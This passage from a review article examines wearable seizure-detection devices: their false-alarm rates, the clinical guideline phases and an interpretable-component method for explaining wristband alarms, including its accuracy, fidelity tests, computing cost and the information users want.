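An algorithm trained on other patients found 447 seizures (73%). It raised an average of 6.2 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day, and only 0.4% of its marks were correct. An expert then reviewed the marked stretches without seeing the video or the hospital EEG. This raised the share of correct marks to 83%, but the expert also discarded more than half of the seizures the algorithm had found. Only 193 were left, or 31% of the total.

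The trace let the expert reject false alarms quickly. Reviewing a day's recording took about eight minutes, or roughly three seconds per mark. The trace was much less help in recognising real seizures, because two channels often don't show them. The expert found 71% of the seizures that had a clear pattern on both the hospital EEG and the wearable, but only 6% of those that began in the frontal lobe. The American rule for EEG software assumes that a qualified reader can verify every mark, and that assumption is much weaker when the reader has only two channels.

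An explanation might help the reader decide which marks to keep. The algorithm analyzed the EEG in two-second pieces and the ECG in 30-second pieces, so the software could show which signal had raised a mark. An expert who saw little in the EEG might then keep the mark if the heart had suddenly sped up. In the study, the expert found 74% of the seizures with a fast heartbeat on the wearable's ECG. But hearts speed up for many reasons, and a reader who trusted this cue too readily would keep more false marks. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger, because the expert saw the signals but no explanation of the algorithm's marks.

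*Improving epilepsy monitoring using long-term, in-home-bi-modal seizure monitoring device* reports a 14-patient pilot in which two neurologists first marked the seizures that patients or caregivers had reported, then searched the rest of each recording for similar patterns. This is a manual version of showing a reader prototypes from the patient's own past seizures. The method depends on someone having noticed at least one seizure, which is least likely for people whose seizures are subtle or happen during sleep.

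### What guidelines and trials ask for

The main clinical guideline is *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), written for the International League Against Epilepsy and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology. Beniczky and colleagues suggested updating it about every two years, but the 2021 version is still the latest.

They sort studies into phases 0 to 4 by how well the design guards against bias. A phase 3 study must meet all of these conditions:

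- The researchers collect the data prospectively at more than one centre.
- At least 20 patients have at least 30 seizures between them.
- A dedicated device analyses the signals during the recording, with an algorithm and threshold fixed beforehand.
- Experts identify the true seizures from video or video-EEG.

Phase 4 studies follow people who use the device at home. Of the 28 studies that Beniczky and colleagues included, only three reached phase 3 and two reached phase 4, and one of these counted as both. Most participants in the phase 4 studies lived in residential care and had severe epilepsy and intellectual disability, so the results may not apply to a teenager living with parents.

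Phase 3 studies showed sensitivity of 90% or more only for tonic-clonic seizures. The devices detected 90–96% of them, with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms a day. The guideline therefore recommends wearables only for tonic-clonic seizures, especially for people who sleep unsupervised but have someone who could reach them within five minutes. The recommendation is conditional because it was unclear whether the alarms prevent deaths.

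Newer work has added evidence, mostly of the same kind:

- Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, carried out a phase 3 trial in patients whose heart activity changes during seizures. They also assessed whether the system could tell automatically if the person's consciousness was impaired.
- Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio (2026), in another review called *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, included 31 studies of tonic-clonic seizures with 2,128 patients. To qualify, a study had to report sensitivity and a false alarm rate.
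- Health Technology Wales (2026) found eight devices with regulatory approval in the United Kingdom. The evidence on them came from twelve observational studies, mainly without a comparison group.

Wearables perform worse on average than in the best trials. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which wearables detected 91% of tonic-clonic seizures. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform* cites the same sensitivity with 2.1 false alarms a day. For someone with one tonic-clonic seizure a month, about one alarm in eight would be real at 0.2 false alarms a day, and about one in 70 at 2.1.

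None of these texts calls for manufacturers to explain individual alarms. Beniczky and colleagues don't discuss explanation. The American Epilepsy Society wants clinicians to know how to interpret device reports and understand the limits of the algorithms. It also supports transparency about algorithm updates and changes in performance over time. This amounts to documenting the device's general behaviour, much like the summaries that the American rule for non-EEG monitors already requires.

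A newer report for the International League Against Epilepsy, *A call for ethical, equitable, and effective artificial intelligence to improve care* (Josephson, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026), states that clinicians should understand the rationale behind AI recommendations and that patients have a right to explanations of decisions affecting their care. It adds that simpler models may be preferable even if they perform somewhat worse. Its examples of explanation are maps for brain images and extracted rules for decision-support systems. The passage on wearables does not mention explanation, and the report does not say what a relative should be told when a wristband raises an alarm.

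### Explaining a wristband's alarm

The most direct attempt to answer that question is *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026). Its starting point is that a heat map over a pulse or movement curve tells people little, because it highlights a stretch of time without saying what was unusual about it. Kuschel and colleagues instead split each signal into parts that already have a meaning:

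| Signal | Components |
|---|---|
| Movement (total acceleration) | Average level; outliers, meaning unusually large movements; remaining activity |
| Pulse | Average heart rate; variability between successive beats |
| Skin conductance | Average of the slow signal; its slow changes; brief rises |
| Skin temperature | Average level; rises; falls |

The split is reversible, so the software can recombine the 11 components into the original signal. It can also rebuild the recording without some of them and feed the result to the unchanged network. The explanation is the smallest set of components that still gives almost the same output.

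To find that set, the program gives each component a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = (1/11) × Σ wᵢ + 25 × max(0, |new output − original output| − 0.01)

The first term falls as the program removes components. The second adds a heavy penalty once the output moves by more than 0.01. Suppose the network's output is 0.95. If removing the temperature rises changes it to 0.945, there is no penalty and the loss falls by 1/11, or about 0.09, so the program removes that component. If removing the average heart rate changes the output to 0.60, the penalty is 25 × 0.34 = 8.5, so the program keeps that component.

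The method replaces removed components with a baseline, the average of the training data, because a heart rate of zero would be unlike anything the network had in its training data. Like a population-wide reference for an EEG map, this baseline does not account for what is normal for the wearer. If someone's resting pulse is always 100, the explanation could include the average heart rate for every alarm. The researchers did not try a personal baseline.

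#### Accuracy

Kuschel and colleagues trained a transformer on raw signals from 37 patients at Boston Children's Hospital who wore a sensor on the wrist or ankle during video-EEG. The patients had 61 seizures, all tonic-clonic. The researchers paired each seizure segment with a seizure-free one of the same length from the same patient and cut both into 60-second windows. They tested the model on patients left out of training.

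They compared it with two simpler approaches. One was a network that received summary features, such as the maximum heart rate, and SHAP then divided the network's output among those features. The other was a linear model that used only the average of each component, so its weights were its explanation.

| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer on raw signals, explained by components | 87.8% |
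| Network on summary features, explained by SHAP | 82.6% |
| Linear model on component averages | 63.6% |

The inherently interpretable model scored 24 percentage points below the transformer on a measure where guessing would give 50%. Josephson and colleagues would accept some loss for a simpler model, but this loss is too large. The result does not rule out interpretable models for wearables, because this one averaged each component over a minute, which removes the rhythm of the shaking. A model that compared new windows with stored examples might do better.

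An accuracy of 87.8% is also far too low for a usable alarm. If the error rate were the same for seizure and seizure-free windows, the network would wrongly mark about 12% of seizure-free minutes as seizures, or about seven an hour. A product would need a higher threshold and some smoothing. The study falls well short of phase 3 because the researchers analysed quality-filtered recordings retrospectively, and recordings made at home would contain noise that these data lack.

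#### Removal tests

To test fidelity, the researchers removed the highest-rated components or features one after another and counted how often the network changed its answer. They also tried removing everything the explanation rated unimportant.

| Removed | Transformer with components: answers changed | Feature network with SHAP: answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 9.7% | 36.1% |
| Top 2 | 16.4% | 41.0% |
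| Top 3 | 15.5% | 42.0% |
| Top 4 | 19.9% | 40.0% |
| Top 5 | 33.9% | 42.0% |
| Top 6 | 38.2% | 46.7% |
| All those rated unimportant | 0% | 6.3% |

Half the windows were seizures, so a network that gave the same answer for every window would change about half its answers, which makes 50% roughly the ceiling. Removing SHAP's top feature brought the share of changed answers most of the way to 50%. Removing the transformer's top component changed far fewer answers, which Kuschel and colleagues take as a sign that the transformer spreads its decision over several components. That is plausible, but the two columns describe different networks, so they can't show which explanation method is more faithful. Removing six of the transformer's 11 components at random would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include it.

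The 0% in the last row is unsurprising. The method keeps whatever it needs to hold the output within about 0.01, so removing the rest should hardly ever change an answer. The result does confirm that the optimisation worked and that the named components were enough for the network's decision.

The signals the method keeps may not be the only ones that would have been enough to trigger the alarm. If a racing pulse and violent shaking would each have triggered it alone, the method can keep the pulse and drop the shaking. A reader would then conclude that movement played no part.

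#### A real seizure and a false alarm

The researchers show one window of each kind:

| | Real seizure | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Falls from over 120 to near 100 | Rises from 95 to a peak of 112 |
| Movement | 0.3 to 2 g, strongest in the first half | 0.7 to 1.2 g, in two bursts in the second half |
| Skin conductance | Falls from 0.75 to about 0.6 microsiemens | Around 0.05 microsiemens |
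| Skin temperature | Rises by 0.2 °C | Steady at 34.8 °C |
| Components in the explanation | Average heart rate, heart-rate variability, movement outliers, movement activity | Average heart rate, heart-rate variability, movement outliers, average movement level |

The explanations for the real seizure and the false alarm share three of their four named components. A phone that displayed "fast pulse and sudden movement" would give a parent the same plausible message in both cases. The fourth component is general activity in the real seizure and average movement level in the false alarm. A parent could not be expected to know what that difference means, and one pair of windows can't establish that it is a reliable sign.

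The measurements are more informative than the explanation. Movement reached 2 g in the seizure and 1.2 g in the false alarm. Skin conductance in the false alarm was so low that the sensor may hardly have been touching the skin. A message such as "check that the band is tight" would give the parent something to do without having to explain the network's reasoning.

An explanation shows why the network raised the alarm, but not whether the child is having a seizure, so even a perfect explanation would not make it safe for a parent to stay in bed. It would matter more to a relative an hour's drive away who has to decide whether to call an ambulance, but wrong reassurance would also be most dangerous for that relative to receive.

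The method is more promising for developers. In explanations averaged over all windows, movement outliers, average heart rate and skin conductance level had the most weight, which fits what doctors know about tonic-clonic seizures. Skin temperature, which has no established link with seizures, also had some weight. Kuschel and colleagues suspect that the random pairing of segments, or blankets over patients' wrists, may have misled the network. A detector that had learned to recognise blankets could fail at home in ways that hospital testing would not reveal.

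### The cost of computing an explanation

Kuschel and colleagues ran 200 rounds of adjustment for each explanation. Each round runs the network forwards on the altered recording, then backwards to work out how to change the weights. They show that the computation required grows with the number of rounds, the number of windows and the size of the network, but they did not measure time, memory or battery use on a device.

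If a backward run takes about as much computing as a forward one, one explanation takes roughly the equivalent of 400 forward runs. A detector that scores a 60-second window every 30 seconds makes 2,880 runs a day, so explaining one alarm a day would add about a seventh to its daily computing, which is manageable. At 150 alarms a day, the rate in the Sensor Dot study, explanations would take about 20 times as much computing as detection.

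Memory may be the harder limit, because a backward run has to store the network's intermediate results, and a small microcontroller may not have room for them. The wristband could send the minute of data to a phone, where its alarm usually goes anyway. A less demanding method would remove each component once and record the change, which takes 11 extra runs and no backward ones. It could miss components that carry the same evidence, as occlusion can with neighbouring EEG channels.

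Users want an alarm within 30 seconds of the start of a seizure, so the device should send the alarm first and any explanation afterward.

### What wearers and caregivers want to be told

The 30-second figure comes from Hadady, Robinson and colleagues (2025), *Users´ perspectives and preferences on using wearables in epilepsy*, a review of more than 30 studies of what people with epilepsy and their caregivers think of these devices. Its themes include usability, comfort, accuracy, cost, privacy and safety, but not explanation, and it describes no study in which users saw a reason for an alarm. Like the clinicians in earlier interviews, users may not ask for explanations if they have never seen one.

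Patients expected a device to find at least 90% of seizures, and the false alarm rates they would accept ranged from one or two a week to one or two a month. The best devices in phase 3 trials raise between one and five false alarms a week. Some adolescents ignored their watches after frequent false alarms, and a third of caregivers in one study said that false alarms made them more anxious. MedLink (2026) quotes James Wheless, who worked on a new smartwatch study, as saying that high false alarm rates can discourage use.

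The table sorts the wishes that bear on information by when they apply. The last column is a suggestion for each.

| When | What users want or societies advise | Source | What a device could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the alarm | Different notifications for different seizure types | Caregivers in Hadady and colleagues | The type, but only if trials have tested the device on it |
| At the alarm | A plan for who responds and how | American Epilepsy Society | The steps agreed with the clinician |
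| At the alarm | Warning of a low battery | Users in Hadady and colleagues | Battery, skin contact and phone connection |
| Afterwards | An automatic seizure diary | Users in Hadady and colleagues | Time and length of each alarm, and whether anyone saw a seizure |
| Afterwards | Reports that clinicians can interpret | American Epilepsy Society | Pulse and movement curves around each alarm |
| Afterwards | Notice of algorithm updates | American Epilepsy Society | A dated note on what changed |

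Hardly any of this requires an explanation of the network. When the alarm sounds, a caregiver most needs an instruction. Jeppesen and colleagues' automatic check of consciousness would add more to that instruction than a list of components could, because whether the person responds bears directly on how urgently they need help.

Explanations are more likely to be useful after an alarm than during it. A family with six false alarms in a month could compare the components listed in each explanation with what the wearer was doing at the time. If all six explanations listed movement outliers, and all six alarms happened during drumming practice, the family could pause the device for drumming. A log of times and activities might reveal the same pattern, which a trial could test by giving half the families only the log.

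Diaries also depend on someone deciding which alarms were real. Many devices let patients or caregivers confirm or cancel an alarm, but Beniczky and colleagues doubt that these decisions are valid. A parent who arrives after a short seizure has ended may find the child asleep and cancel the alarm. A message attributing the alarm to movement would make that mistake more likely, and the doctor would then choose a dose using a diary that is missing a seizure.

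Experts may be able to settle some of these cases without EEG. Beniczky and colleagues cite a study in which experts accurately confirmed which events were seizures by looking at muscle signals that an algorithm had marked. A wristband has no muscle sensor, but it could save pulse and movement curves for a clinician to judge in the same way. Researchers would have to test how often these judgements agree with video-EEG before doctors relied on them.
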